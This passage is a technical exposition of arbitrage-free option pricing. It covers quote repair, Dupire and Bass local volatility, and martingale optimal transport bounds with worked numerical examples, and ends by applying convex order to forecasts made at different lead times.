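The payoff is a triangle of height h and width 2h, so its area is h². If h is small, the density hardly changes across the triangle, so the butterfly costs about h² p(K). Dividing its cost, C(K − h) − 2C(K) + C(K + h), by h² gives an estimate of p(K).

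Suppose the three calls cost 30, 7.5 and 0. The butterfly then costs 30 − 15 + 0 = 15. If the share can only end at 70, 100 or 130, the butterfly pays 30 at 100 and nothing otherwise, so the probability of 100 must be 15/30 = 1/2. But the same three quotes also fit a share that ends at 85 or 115 with equal probability, in which case the butterfly always pays 15. Quotes at a few strikes do not determine the distribution, so we have to interpolate between them.

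Since a butterfly never pays less than zero, it can't have a negative price. If the call at 100 cost 16, a trader would receive 2 for taking on the butterfly and could never lose. To rule out such trades among options with one expiry date, call prices must be convex in the strike, and their slope must lie between −1 and 0.

### A failure of convex order as a trade

Options with different expiry dates allow another kind of arbitrage. Suppose the one-month quotes imply a share price of 90 or 110, and the two-month quotes a price of 95 or 105, each with probability one half. The distribution narrows over time, so no martingale fits both sets of quotes. With a strike of 100, the one-month call costs 5 but the two-month call costs only 2.5.

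A trader sells the one-month call, buys the two-month call and keeps the difference of 2.5. If the share is at 90 after a month, the one-month call expires worthless and the trader does nothing more. If the share is at 110, the trader pays 10 to the call's owner, sells a borrowed share for 110 and buys it back a month later.

| After one month | After two months | First call | Borrowed share | Second call | Total, including the initial 2.5 |
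|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 0 | – | 0 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 105 | 0 | – | 5 | 7.5 |
| 110 | 95 | −10 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 110 | 105 | −10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The trader profits on every path the share price could take, not just these four. If the first call ends above its strike, the trader sells a share and pays the call's owner, which leaves exactly 100. The second call guarantees that the trader can buy the share back for 100 or less. This is called calendar arbitrage, and it is possible whenever a call that expires earlier costs more than a later one with the same strike. With interest, the comparison uses each strike divided by the forward price, which is the price agreed today for delivery on the expiry date.

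The trade assumes that the trader can sell the share at the price that settles the option. In practice, traders sell at a lower price than they buy, and the gap is called the bid–ask spread. If the first call settled at 110 but buyers paid only 107 for the share, the last row of the table would show a loss of 0.5. Gerhold and Gülüm (2016), in *Consistency of option prices under bid-ask spreads*, show that a large enough spread on the share can defeat any such strategy, so they look for the smallest spread that would explain the quotes.

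They solved this problem for a single expiry date. For several dates, they found conditions that quotes must satisfy and later conjectured that these were also sufficient. Lee (2026), in *Multi-maturity consistency of option prices under bounded bid-ask spreads*, corrected a sign in the conditions and proved that the corrected conditions are still insufficient. In one version of Lee's counterexample, the bid-ask spread on the share can be as wide as 1 on later dates. Today the share costs 6.01, a call with strike 3 and the earlier expiry sells for 4.99, and a call with strike 5 and the later expiry costs 2.01.

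The trader buys two thirds of a share and one third of the later call, and sells the earlier call, which leaves 0.31 in cash. If the share is below 3 on the first date, the trader sells the two thirds. Otherwise the trader sells a whole share, a third of it borrowed, and has at least 2 left after paying the earlier call's owner. Buying back the borrowed third costs at most 2 after subtracting the later call's payoff. The 0.31 is therefore a riskless profit, although the quotes satisfy all the corrected conditions.

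### Repairing inconsistent quotes

Most apparent arbitrage in recorded prices is not a real opportunity. Databases often record the midpoint between bid and ask, where trading may not be possible, and some quotes are out of date. Cohen and colleagues examined closing midpoints for currency options from November 2007 to May 2018, with 117 options per currency pair each day. Emerging-market currencies had more arbitrage violations. For almost all major currencies, the median share of violations involving more than one expiry date was close to 100%. A long run of mild violations came from overpriced one-day options, and they suspect the data provider's cleaning method caused the overpricing.

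Cohen and colleagues look for the smallest total change in prices, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, that removes all the violations. Every no-arbitrage condition is a linear inequality in the prices, so this is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Repairing a day's euro–dollar option prices took less than 0.05 seconds. The method tends to alter a few prices and leave the rest alone. Practitioners more commonly fit a smooth surface, which changes nearly every price, or discard suspicious quotes, which loses information. A refined version of the method penalises changes within a price's bid–ask spread lightly and changes beyond it heavily. If the solution still pushes a price outside its spread, there is an arbitrage that a trader could carry out at the quoted prices.

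In *Peacocks nearby*, Gerhold and Gülüm consider the largest change in any call price instead of the total. For distributions with the same mean, there is a peacock whose call prices are all within ε of the original ones exactly when no earlier call costs more than 2ε above a later call with the same strike. They also give an explicit repair. If m is the mean, the repaired call price at strike K on date n is

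max{ max(m − K, 0), C₁(K) − ε, …, Cₙ(K) − ε }.

We lower every curve by ε and then, for each date, take the highest curve up to that date. The first term keeps each call's price at or above what it would be if the share were certain to end at its mean.

In the 90/110 and 95/105 example, the earlier call costs at most 2.5 more than the later call with the same strike, so ε = 1.25. The repaired price is 92.5 or 107.5 with equal probability on both dates, and both calls at 100 cost 3.75. If the bid and ask prices were 1.25 below and above each quote, a trader would sell the first call for 3.75, buy the second for 3.75, and make no initial profit.

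This repair has the odd effect of keeping the share price constant throughout the second month, because a martingale with the same distribution on two dates cannot move between them. Gerhold and Gülüm show that there are always infinitely many other peacocks within the same distance. The repair also depends on the criterion we choose. With only the two quotes at strike 100, the minimum total change is 2.5 however we divide it between them, so we could change only one quote.

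### Dupire's local volatility formula

Once the quotes are consistent, Kellerer's theorem guarantees that a martingale fits them, but usually many do. Dupire's 1994 model selects one by assuming that the price moves continuously and that its volatility depends only on the date and the current price:

dSₜ = σ(t, Sₜ) dBₜ,

where B is a Brownian motion. Over a short time dt, the price changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ² dt. (Practitioners usually express volatility as a fraction of the share price.)

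To find σ, compare two calls with strike K that expire at t and t + dt. Away from K, the payoff of a call is a straight line, and the random change, with mean zero, does not alter the average of a straight line. Only paths close to K can make the later call worth more. Their contribution is proportional to the density at K and to the variance of the change, which gives

∂C/∂t = ½ σ²(t, K) ∂²C/∂K².

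Rearranging gives Dupire's formula,

σ²(t, K) = 2 (∂C/∂t) / (∂²C/∂K²).

As a check, suppose a share starts at 100 and has constant volatility 10, with time in years. A call with strike 100 that expires in one year is worth 3.99, and its price rises with time to expiry at a rate of 1.995 per year. The density of the share price at 100 after one year is 0.0399. The formula gives 2 × 1.995/0.0399 = 100, which is the square of the volatility.

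The numerator is the price of a calendar trade and the denominator is the price of a butterfly. Calendar arbitrage would therefore make the squared volatility negative, so it has to be removed from the quotes first. The formula also requires call prices for every strike and expiry date, but a market quotes only some of them. Acciaio, Marini and Pammer (2023), in *Calibration of the Bass Local Volatility model*, note that interpolating the missing prices is sensitive to numerical errors. In the example above, with strikes 5 apart, an error of 0.1 in the price of the middle call changes the estimated density by 2 × 0.1/25 = 0.008, or about a fifth.

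Interpolation can still work well on clean data. *If Not Now, Then When?* (2026), a study of when to exercise options, fits Dupire's model to 100 computed prices across four expiry dates and 25 strikes, with an average error of 0.74%.

*Local Stochastic Volatility Iterations* (2026) starts from real quotes for options on the S&P 500 share index. It first compares the prices of calls and puts, which are options to sell, to find the forward price and the discount factor, today's value of one dollar paid on the expiry date. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike K amounts to agreeing to buy the index for K. The difference between their prices is therefore a straight line in K. Its slope gives the discount factor, and the forward price is the strike at which the difference is zero. The paper then fits an arbitrage-free surface to the quotes and applies Dupire's formula. The result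 is the target for a richer model in which volatility also has its own random component.

One can also avoid differentiating the quotes. *Quantum Calibration of Local-Volatility Surfaces from Sparse Option Quotes* (2026) starts with a candidate for the squared volatility σ², computes the call prices it implies from Dupire's equation, and adjusts the candidate until those prices match the market. The candidate is a small positive constant plus a combination of non-negative curves with non-negative weights, so σ² is always positive.

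### The Bass martingale between two dates

The Bass martingale is the continuous martingale that matches the complete distributions on two expiry dates while staying as close as possible to a Brownian motion, so it needs no interpolation between the dates. Among martingales of the form dMₜ = σₜ dBₜ over one unit of time with the right distributions at both ends, it minimises the expected value of ∫(σₜ − 1)² dt. The variances of the two distributions determine the expected value of ∫σₜ² dt, so this is equivalent to maximising the average volatility, which favours steady movement over bursts.

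The construction reads the share price off a Brownian motion. We start the Brownian motion at a random point, let it run for one unit of time, and convert its final position into a price with a function f that never decreases. At any earlier time t, the price is the expected final price given the current position:

Mₜ = E[f(B₁) | Bₜ].

This is a martingale by the tower rule. The remaining step is to choose the starting points and f so that both distributions match their targets.

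In the consistent example from the previous section, the price is 90 or 110 on the first date and 70, 100 or 130 on the second, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The solution starts the Brownian motion at −0.586 or 0.586 with equal chances. The final price is 70 if the Brownian motion ends below −0.797, 130 if it ends above 0.797, and 100 in between. From the upper starting point, the chances of 70, 100 and 130 are 1/12, 1/2 and 5/12, so the expected price is 110, as required.

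We can find these numbers by repeated correction. We start by assuming that the Brownian motion always starts at 0. A quarter of the paths then end above 0.674, so we set the two thresholds at ±0.674. With these thresholds, a path starting at 0.54 has an expected final price of 110, so 0.54 becomes the next guess for the starting point. Repeating both steps gives 0.578, then 0.585, and the sequence approaches 0.586.

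Conze and Henry-Labordère proposed this kind of iteration for option pricing. Acciaio and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, it converges from any initial guess, and a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The main condition is that martingale couplings can move some probability from any part of the first distribution to any part of the second. Otherwise, one splits the range of prices into intervals and solves the problem on each separately.

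*Robust and Fast Bass Local Volatility* (2024) uses option prices from geometric Brownian motion to test the effect of stopping the iteration early. The Bass martingale for these prices is geometric Brownian motion itself, so the exact volatility is known, and the fitted volatilities were very close to it.

With more than two expiry dates, one builds a Bass martingale between each date and the next. As the gaps between dates shrink to zero, the result converges to Dupire's model, if that model exists and has the strong Markov property. Acciaio and colleagues report that, in Conze and Henry-Labordère's experiments, the Bass model could be 80 times faster than Dupire's. The Bass model still requires a full distribution on each expiry date, so it needs interpolation between strikes.

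Another drawback is that volatility can jump at the expiry dates, where one Bass martingale ends and the next begins. *Mimicking Volatilities under Marginal Constraints via $q_x$-Bass Martingales* (Marini, 2026) replaces Brownian motion with a reference model of the user's choice, which may reduce or remove the jumps. The method also fits the distributions and the links between them together, directly from option prices, so there is no need to reconstruct a density from a few strikes. For noisy or inconsistent quotes, Marini proposes a relaxed version that allows pricing errors but penalises them, which repairs the quotes and builds the model in one step.

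The method in Kay (2025), *Multi-Dimensional Martingales from Mutual Information*, also needs only a finite list of option prices, but it selects the martingale that minimises mutual information, a measure of how far prices on different dates are from being independent. The method extends to several assets, where Dupire's formula has no natural counterpart. Apart from numerical error, it succeeds exactly when the quotes contain no arbitrage, so it can also be used to test for arbitrage.

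Dupire's formula, the Bass martingale and Kay's method can all fit the same quotes but give different joint distributions of the share price across dates. Beiglböck, Henry-Labordère and Penkner (2011) point out in *Model-Independent Bounds for Option Prices* that models fitted to the same market data can give a wide range of prices for a contract whose payoff depends on the share price on several dates.

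## Martingale optimal transport: the range of all models that fit

Martingale optimal transport finds the highest and lowest values that a contract can have among all martingales that fit the option prices.

### Adding the martingale condition to optimal transport

In 1781, Monge studied the cheapest way to move earth from one set of places to another, given how much earth each starting place holds, how much each destination needs, and the cost c(x, y) of moving one unit from x to y. Kantorovich later let the earth from one place go to several destinations. A transport plan is then a coupling of two distributions, and the best plan has the lowest average cost. Bäuerle and Schmithals (2019), in *Martingale Optimal Transport in the Discrete Case via Simple Linear Programming Techniques*, explain how this carries over to finance, where x and y are a share's prices on two dates and c(x, y) is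 the payoff of a contract.

In the 90/110 example, the second price is 70, 100 or 130, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The ordinary transport plan that minimizes the average distance moved keeps the prices in order. It sends 90 to 70 or 100, and 110 to 100 or 130, with equal probability in each case, and the average distance is 15. This plan is not a martingale, because the expected price after 90 is 85. Every martingale coupling of these two distributions has an average distance of about 16.7.

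When there are finitely many possible prices, the problem is a linear programme. The unknowns are the probabilities q(x, y) of each pair of prices. We maximise or minimise the expected payoff, which is the sum of q(x, y) c(x, y) over all pairs, subject to these conditions:

- For each x, the sum of q(x, y) over y equals the probability of x on the first date.
- For each y, the sum of q(x, y) over x equals the probability of y on the second date.
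- For each x, the sum of q(x, y)(y − x) over y is zero, which is the martingale condition.
- No q(x, y) is negative.

The example has six unknowns and seven equations, but two of the equations are redundant because the distributions have the same total probability and the same mean. This leaves one unknown free. We can take it to be a, the chance that a price of 90 goes to 130, where a lies between 0 and 1/6.

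A claim that pays 1 if the price goes to 90 and then to 130 is worth a/2, because half of all paths go to 90 first. Its value therefore lies between 0 and 1/12. Without the martingale condition it could be worth as much as 1/4, since the quarter of paths that end at 130 could all have come from 90. Some claims have a lower bound above zero. For example, a claim that pays 1 if the price goes to 90 and then to 100 is worth 1/3 − a, which is at least 1/6.

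### The cheapest portfolio that covers the claim

The upper bound of 1/12 is also the cost of a portfolio that pays at least as much as the claim on every path. To build it, a trader buys a claim that pays 1 if the second price is 130, for 1/4, and sells a claim that pays 1/3 if the first price is 110, for 1/6. If the first price is 110, the trader also sells 1/30 of a share at that price and buys it back on the second date. The total cost is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

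| Path | Claim at 130, bought | Claim at 110, sold | Share sold at 110 | Total | Payoff to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, then 70 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 90, then 100 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 90, then 130 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 110, then 70 | 0 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 110, then 100 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 110, then 130 | 1 | −1/3 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary calls are enough to build this portfolio. One thirtieth of a second-date call with strike 100 pays 1 at 130 and nothing at 70 or 100. One sixtieth of a first-date call with strike 90 pays 1/3 at 110 and nothing at 90.

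If someone offered 0.10 for the claim, the trader could sell it, buy the portfolio for 0.083 and keep about 0.017 whatever happened. No such trade exists at any price between the bounds, because some martingale fits both the option prices and the claim's price.

In general, the trader chooses a payoff φ(x) from options that expire on the first date, a payoff ψ(y) from options that expire on the second, and a number of shares h(x) to hold in between. These cover the contract if

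φ(x) + ψ(y) + h(x)(y − x) ≥ c(x, y) for all x and y.

Finding the cheapest cover is the dual of the original problem. Under any martingale coupling, the trading profit h(x)(y − x) is zero on average, and the averages of φ and ψ depend only on the marginals. The cost of any cover is therefore at least the expected payoff in every model that fits. When there are finitely many possible prices, the cheapest cover costs exactly as much as the highest expected payoff, by the duality theorem for linear programmes. For the lower bound, the dual problem is to find the most expensive portfolio that never pays more than the contract.

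The dual solution also identifies the extreme models. The cover in the table pays more than the claim on only one path, 110 followed by 70. The claim is therefore worth less than 1/12 in any model that gives this path positive probability. The chance of going from 110 to 70 is 1/6 − a, so only the model with a = 1/6 reaches the bound.

### Duality for continuous prices

With a continuum of possible prices, the theorem for finite linear programmes no longer applies. In *Model-Independent Bounds for Option Prices*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, Beiglböck and colleagues proved that the two problems still have the same value, for any finite number of dates. Their theorem for the upper bound has three conditions:

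- At least one martingale has the given marginals.
- The payoff is at most K(1 + |s₁| + … + |sₙ|) for some constant K, where s₁, …, sₙ are the prices on the n dates.
- The payoff is upper semicontinuous, which means that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value.

For the lower bound, the negative of the payoff must meet the same conditions. Under these conditions, some model attains the bound. A cheapest cover may not exist, but covers that combine finitely many calls with trading in the share come as close to the lowest cost as we like.

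The proof reduces the problem to ordinary transport. We drop the martingale condition, subtract the trading profit h(x)(y − x) from the payoff, and take the lowest average over all trading rules h. For a martingale, this leaves the average payoff unchanged. If a coupling is not a martingale, some rule makes a profit on average, and scaling it up drives the result to minus infinity, so these couplings never give the maximum. The set of couplings is compact, so we can exchange the order of the maximum over couplings and the minimum over h. For each fixed h, this leaves an ordinary transport problem, for which duality was already known.

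The condition on jumps is necessary. Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi (2016), in *Complete Duality for Martingale Optimal Transport on the Line*, give an example in which the price is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on both dates. A martingale with the same distribution on two dates cannot move between them, so a contract that pays 1 if the price changes at all is worth nothing. But covering it on every path costs 1, because if φ(x) + ψ(y) + h(x)(y − x) is at least 1 whenever y differs from x, then letting y approach x shows that φ(x) + ψ(x) must be at least 1 for almost every x.

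They require a cover only on paths that some martingale could take. By Jensen's inequality, a call with strike K is worth at least as much on the second date as on the first, given any first price. If its price today is the same for both dates, equality must hold for almost every first price, so a path that starts on one side of K never ends on the other, and K is called a barrier. Apart from starting or finishing prices that have probability zero, the paths that no martingale can take are exactly those that cross a barrier. In the uniform example every price is a barrier, so a cover need only work when the price doesn't change, and such a cover costs nothing.

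With this change, the two problems have the same value for every payoff that is bounded below, however irregular, and a cheapest cover exists whenever that value is finite. The theorem covers one step of a single price. It also needs a broader definition of cost. Suppose the first price is a positive whole number with a finite mean but infinite variance, and the price then falls by 1, stays the same or rises by 1 with equal chances. A contract that pays 1 if the price changes is worth 2/3. The cheapest cover pays the squared change,

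(y − x)² = y² − x² − 2x(y − x).

Options that pay x² and y² would each have an infinite price here, but the difference between them has a price of only 2/3. Beiglböck, Nutz and Touzi therefore define a single price for the pair.

### The left-curtain coupling

The left-curtain coupling, which Beiglböck and Juillet introduced, gives the highest value for every payoff in one large class, and we can build it without solving a linear programme. We take the first-date prices from lowest to highest and spread the probability of each as little as possible over the part of the second distribution not already matched to lower prices.

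In the 90/110 example, the second-date prices nearest to 90 are 70 and 100. To keep the mean at 90, one third of the paths from 90 must go to 70 and two thirds to 100. Both prices have enough probability to allow this, so no path from 90 reaches 130, and a = 0. The paths from 110 account for the remaining probability at each second-date price.

Sometimes the nearest destinations fill up. Bäuerle and Schmithals give an example in which the first price is 1 or 3, with equal chances, and the second is 0, 2 or 5, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The paths from 1 have total probability 1/2, so we would send 1/4 to 0 and 1/4 to 2, but 2 has room for only 1/6. We instead send 1/6 to each. To keep the mean at 1, we split the remaining 1/6 into 2/15 at 0 and 1/30 at 5. The paths from 3 take the probability that is left, 1/5 at 0 and 3/10 at 5. With N first-date prices and M second-date prices,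 the procedure takes at most N + M − 1 steps.

In the resulting coupling, a lower starting price never goes to destinations on both sides of a point y while a higher starting price goes to y. If another coupling contains this pattern, we can remove it by redirecting some paths from the lower price to y, and an equal share of paths from the higher price away from y to the two outer destinations. With the right proportions, this swap preserves both marginals and the martingale condition.

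The swap spreads out the destinations of the higher starting price x′ and concentrates those of the lower starting price x, so it raises the expected payoff if c(x′, y) − c(x, y) is a strictly convex function of y. If that holds for every pair of starting prices, the left-curtain coupling gives the highest value. For smooth payoffs, it is enough that the derivative of c, taken once in x and twice in y, is positive. Economists call a similar condition the Spence–Mirrlees condition.

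A contract that pays x(y − x)², the squared change multiplied by the first price, satisfies this condition. In the 90/110 example it is worth 36,500 − 18,000a, which is highest when a = 0. For the claim that pays 1 if 90 is followed by 130, the difference is 0 at 70 and 100 and −1 at 130. This is concave, so the left-curtain coupling gives the lowest value, 0. Its mirror image, which starts from the highest price, has a = 1/6 and gives the highest value, 1/12.

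If the first distribution is continuous, the left-curtain coupling sends each starting price to at most two later prices. Suppose that the price differs from today's by x on the first date and y on the second, with x uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and y between −2 and 2. From x, the coupling moves up to y = (3x + 1)/2 with probability 3/4 and down to y = −(x + 3)/2 with probability 1/4. Under this coupling, a contract paying x(y − x)² is worth 1/2, the highest value possible with these distributions.

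Many payoffs, such as the distance |y − x|, belong to neither class. Minimising the expected distance with these uniform distributions requires three possible destinations for some starting prices.

### Narrowing the range with more information

Options often expire on dates that a contract does not mention. Their prices can still narrow the range, because a model must fit them too. If a contract depends on two dates, adding a date between them can never widen the range, since every model that fits all three dates also fits the original two.

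Suppose we add an expiry date between the two dates of the 90/110 example, and option prices imply that the price on that date is 85 or 115 with equal chances. A call with strike 100 costs 7.5 for both the intermediate and the last date, so 100 is a barrier that the price cannot cross between those dates. From 115, the price must therefore go to 100 or 130, with equal chances. From 90, the price reaches 115 with probability 1/6. The claim on 90 followed by 130 is therefore worth 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/24 in every model, and the range shrinks to a single value.

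Other intermediate prices may not narrow the range. If the intermediate price is 80, 100 or 120, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the range is still 0 to 1/12. Half the paths from 90 and half of those from 110 can pass through 100. In one extreme model, the paths that reach 100 from 90 stay there, while some of those from 110 go on to 70 or 130. In the other, the paths from 110 stay at 100, while some of those from 90 go on to 70 or 130. Both models depend on the price's history, so a trader who assumed that the price was Markov would find a narrower range.

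Sester (2023) shows in *On intermediate Marginals in Martingale Optimal Transportation* that adding an intermediate distribution leaves a bound unchanged exactly when some model that attains the bound can also fit that distribution. For the uniform distributions above, the lower bound on the expected distance |y − x| is about 0.593 with two dates. Suppose the intermediate price is −1 or 1, with equal chances. From x, the price reaches 1 with probability (1 + x)/2, and the expected distance from x to the final price is then at least 1 − x. Weighting this by its probability and adding the corresponding term for −1 gives at least 1 − x², which averages 2/3, so the lower bound rises to at least 2/3.

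Sester also considers a share that costs 100 today and whose price on each date has the distribution of a random walk that moves up or down by 1 in each of six periods. The contract pays the rise from the first date to the sixth, or nothing if the price falls. Adding the distributions for dates two to five narrows the range, and it narrows faster if we start with date five than with date two. With all four, the bounds meet at about 0.94. This happens because possible prices on consecutive dates differ by an odd number, so each squared change is at least 1. The variance grows by exactly 1 per period, so every change must be 1 or −1, and only the random walk fits.

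Traders can also buy and sell options after the first day. In *Model-Free Price Bounds Under Dynamic Option Trading*, Neufeld and Sester (2021) show that this can narrow the range if the trader assumes limits on the future prices of those options. In the 90/110 example, a call with strike 100 that expires on the second date will be worth 30a if the first price is 90. A trader who assumes that it will then cost between 1 and 3 can conclude that a lies between 1/30 and 1/10, and hence that the claim is worth between 1/60 and 1/20. If that assumption is wrong, the claim's value may lie outside this range. Neufeld and Sester also prove a corresponding duality theorem, in which the option prices must be martingales as well.

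### Computing the bounds

For two dates with 100 possible prices each, the linear programme has 10,000 unknowns, and ordinary software can solve it easily. But the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of dates, so six dates would require a trillion.

Continuous distributions need a grid, but rounding prices to the grid can destroy the convex order, and then no martingale fits. One remedy is to allow small violations of the martingale condition and reduce them as the grid becomes finer. Mattesini and Wiesel (2026), in *On the Continuity of Martingale Optimal Transport in Higher Dimensions*, credit Guo and Obłój with a method of this kind that converges for several dates and assets. When the market quotes only a few strikes, Sester allows the price to equal only those strikes and obtains the probabilities from changes in the slope of the call prices. This keeps the programme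 small but leaves out distributions that fit the same quotes and allow prices between the strikes.

For larger problems, researchers add a penalty based on relative entropy, which here equals the mutual information that Kay's method minimises. They maximise the expected payoff minus ε times the relative entropy, for some small positive ε. The solution has the form

q(x, y) = μ(x) ν(y) exp{ [c(x, y) − φ(x) − ψ(y) − h(x)(y − x)] / ε },

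where μ and ν are the two marginals. The expression in square brackets is minus the amount by which the portfolio overpays. As ε shrinks, any path on which the portfolio pays too much becomes extremely unlikely.

A Sinkhorn algorithm finds φ, ψ and h by adjusting φ to match the first marginal, then ψ to match the second, then h to correct every conditional mean. Each adjustment slightly upsets the conditions met by the others, so the algorithm repeats the cycle. Under the solution, the claim on 90 followed by 130 is worth 0.053 when ε = 1, 0.077 when ε = 0.25, and an amount within 0.0001 of the true bound of 1/12 when ε = 0.1.

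*An efficient algorithm for entropic optimal transport under martingale-type constraints* (Tang, Shavlovsky and colleagues, 2025) speeds up these cycles with Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives. Most of the second derivatives are close to zero, so each step takes little computation. The solutions satisfy the martingale condition only approximately, within a tolerance the user can control.

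Two papers prove that algorithms of this type converge, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor in each cycle. Kazeykina, Ren and Wang (2026), in *Exponential convergence of Sinkhorn algorithm for entropy martingale optimal transport*, assume among other things that the second-date prices fill a bounded region without gaps and that the first-date prices lie inside it. This excludes distributions on a few separate prices, like those in the 90/110 example, although the method works there too. Bifronte, Ley and Sylvestre (2026), in *On the Linear Convergence of SISTA for Entropic Martingale Optimal Transport*, prove a similar result for any number of assets. Their algorithm matches the marginals exactly but takes only a small step towards the correct means in each cycle, which is simpler to compute. Both theorems apply to the problem with the entropy penalty, so their bounds don't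 include the error from ε itself.

### How errors in the distributions affect the bounds

The distributions come from noisy prices, but for a single asset a small error in them cannot change the bounds a great deal, provided that the payoff is continuous and grows at most linearly and the distributions remain in convex order. Juillet's *Stability of the shadow projection and the left-curtain coupling* shows that the left-curtain coupling also depends continuously on the marginals.

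With two or more assets, the bounds can jump. Brückerhoff and Juillet found the first example, and this is a small version of it. A point in the plane starts at (1, 0) or (2, 0) with equal probability, then moves a distance of 1 in either direction along a line tilted slightly from the horizontal. The point's coordinate perpendicular to that line has the same distribution on both dates, so it cannot change under any martingale. Each point must therefore stay on its own line, and only one martingale fits. The expected distance moved is 1, however small the tilt.

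With no tilt, the point moves only along the horizontal axis. It starts at 1 or 2 and ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3, with equal chances. Half the paths can now stay put while the others go to 0 or 3, which makes the expected distance only 2/3. The lower bound therefore drops suddenly when the tilt disappears.

Errors of this kind always make the estimated range too narrow. A limit of martingale couplings is again a martingale coupling, so any excess width disappears as the estimated distributions approach the true ones. The range can still remain too narrow, because the true distributions may allow models that none of the estimates allowed. A trader who relied on such a range might mistake a fair price for an arbitrage opportunity.

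In November 2026, Mattesini and Wiesel found conditions that rule out these jumps. Each pair of estimated distributions must have at least one martingale coupling whose probabilities can be bounded relative to those of the independent coupling with the same marginals. For every pair of prices, the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between κ and 1/κ, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for all the estimates. In the 90/110 example, the coupling with a = 1/12 has ratios between 1/3 and 5/3, so κ = 1/3 works. The true second-date distribution must also spread in every direction. In the plane, this means it cannot lie on a single line.

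Under these conditions, the bounds converge for every continuous payoff that grows at most linearly. If the payoff changes at a limited rate and the prices are bounded, the error in the bounds is at most proportional to the square root of the error in the distributions, once that error is small. Reducing the error in the distributions a hundredfold therefore guarantees only about a tenfold reduction in the error in the bounds.

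The tilted lines violate both conditions, since each starting point has only two possible destinations and the limit lies on a line. Mattesini and Wiesel show that the condition on κ is not enough by itself. In their counterexample, the second-date points lie in a thin band around a shallow parabola, with height about εy² at horizontal position y. The martingale condition for the height then almost fixes the average of y² for each starting point. Let x be the horizontal starting position. When the parabola flattens into a line, this restriction disappears, and the lowest expected value of (1 + x)(y − x)² drops by at least 1/540.

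Jumps are possible even when the limit is not flat. Beiglböck, Hasenbichler and Pammer (2026), in *Bass martingales need not stretch*, study the highest possible average volatility, which a Bass martingale attains for a single asset. In any dimension above one, they construct bounded distributions that spread in every direction and converge in a very strong sense, with the probabilities of all events converging at the same rate. The highest average volatility jumps in the limit, and no martingales that fit the approximating distributions come close to the best martingale for the limit. Under Mattesini and Wiesel's conditions, martingales that come close would always exist, so no single κ can work for these distributions.

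The same paper corrects an earlier claim that every Bass martingale is optimal. With two or more assets, two different Bass martingales can have the same marginals, and at most one of them has the highest average volatility. A calibration algorithm that searches for a Bass martingale could return one that is not optimal. This cannot happen with a single asset. It also cannot happen with several assets if martingales can link all parts of the two distributions and the first-date prices stay inside the region that the second-date prices span, at least some fixed distance from its edge.

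## Applying the theory to forecasts made at different dates

A ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens is worth the event's probability, in dollars, to a coherent forecaster who ignores risk and interest. We can therefore apply the theory of option prices to forecasts by replacing the share price with the probability. The distribution of a forecaster's probabilities over many questions, all with the same lead time (the time left until the target date), replaces the distribution that option prices imply for one expiry date.

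| Option market | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Share price | Probability given to a question |
| Expiry date | Lead time, such as sixty days or seven days |
| Distribution implied by option prices | Share of questions at each probability |
| Price of a call with strike K | Average of max(p − K, 0) over the questions |

We need many questions because each gives only one forecast at each lead time. If we pick a question at random and follow it, a coherent forecaster's probabilities still form a martingale, since revisions that average zero on every question also average zero over all of them. The record will show roughly the same averages if the forecaster's model of the world is about right and the questions are numerous and varied. Variety matters because the forecasts on a hundred questions about the same election could all move together.

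The sample must also contain the same questions at every lead time, including those already settled. Suppose each of many events has a 7% chance of happening in any year, and so a 30% chance of happening before a deadline five years away. After one year, 7% of the events have happened, and the forecast for the others has fallen to 25%. The average over all the questions is still 30%. If we dropped the settled ones, the average would fall from 30% to 25%, and we might wrongly blame the forecaster.

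### Later forecasts must be more spread out

Jensen's inequality gives the same rule for forecasts as for share prices. As the lead time shrinks, the forecasts must keep the same mean and increase in convex order.

*Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) considers a match between two equal teams. The home team's chance of winning is 50% before the match and 0% or 100% after it. Suppose the points differences in the two halves are independent and have the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero. If the home team leads by z at half-time, it wins unless it loses the second half by at least z. Its chance of winning is therefore F(z), where F is the distribution function of the points difference in one half. Applying a continuous random variable's own distribution function to it gives a uniform distribution, so the half-time probabilities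 should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Aldous compared this with prediction market prices for 30 baseball games that started near 50%. Halfway through the games, the prices ranged from 7% to 93%, with a mean of 49.6%, and were roughly uniform.

The spread does not have to grow steadily. Foster and Stine simulated the quantity from their earlier example, which keeps 0.8 of its value each day, and forecast the probability that it would be at most 1 on day 40. The forecast stayed near 73% until about day 25, because shocks before then would have almost died out by day 40.

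As with option prices, we check the convex order by comparing the averages of max(p − t, 0) at every threshold t between 0 and 1. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, interprets this average as the value of the forecasts to someone who acts only when the probability exceeds t. Suppose a precaution costs t dollars and saves one dollar if the event happens. Taking it when the probability is p gains p − t dollars on average, so it is worth taking only if p is above t. Calibrated forecasts that are larger in convex order are therefore at least as valuable for this choice, whatever the precaution costs. If one set of forecasts has a higher average at some thresholds and a lower average at others, neither set is better for everyone.

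Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, proved a similar result for accuracy scores. They considered every penalty of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is convex. Taking φ(z) = z² gives (y − x)², the Brier score. If the forecasts are calibrated, the last term averages zero, so the average penalty is the average of φ(y) minus the average of φ(x). For the same outcomes, a larger average of φ(x) means a lower penalty. One set of calibrated forecasts therefore scores at least as well as another on every such penalty exactly when it is larger in convex order.

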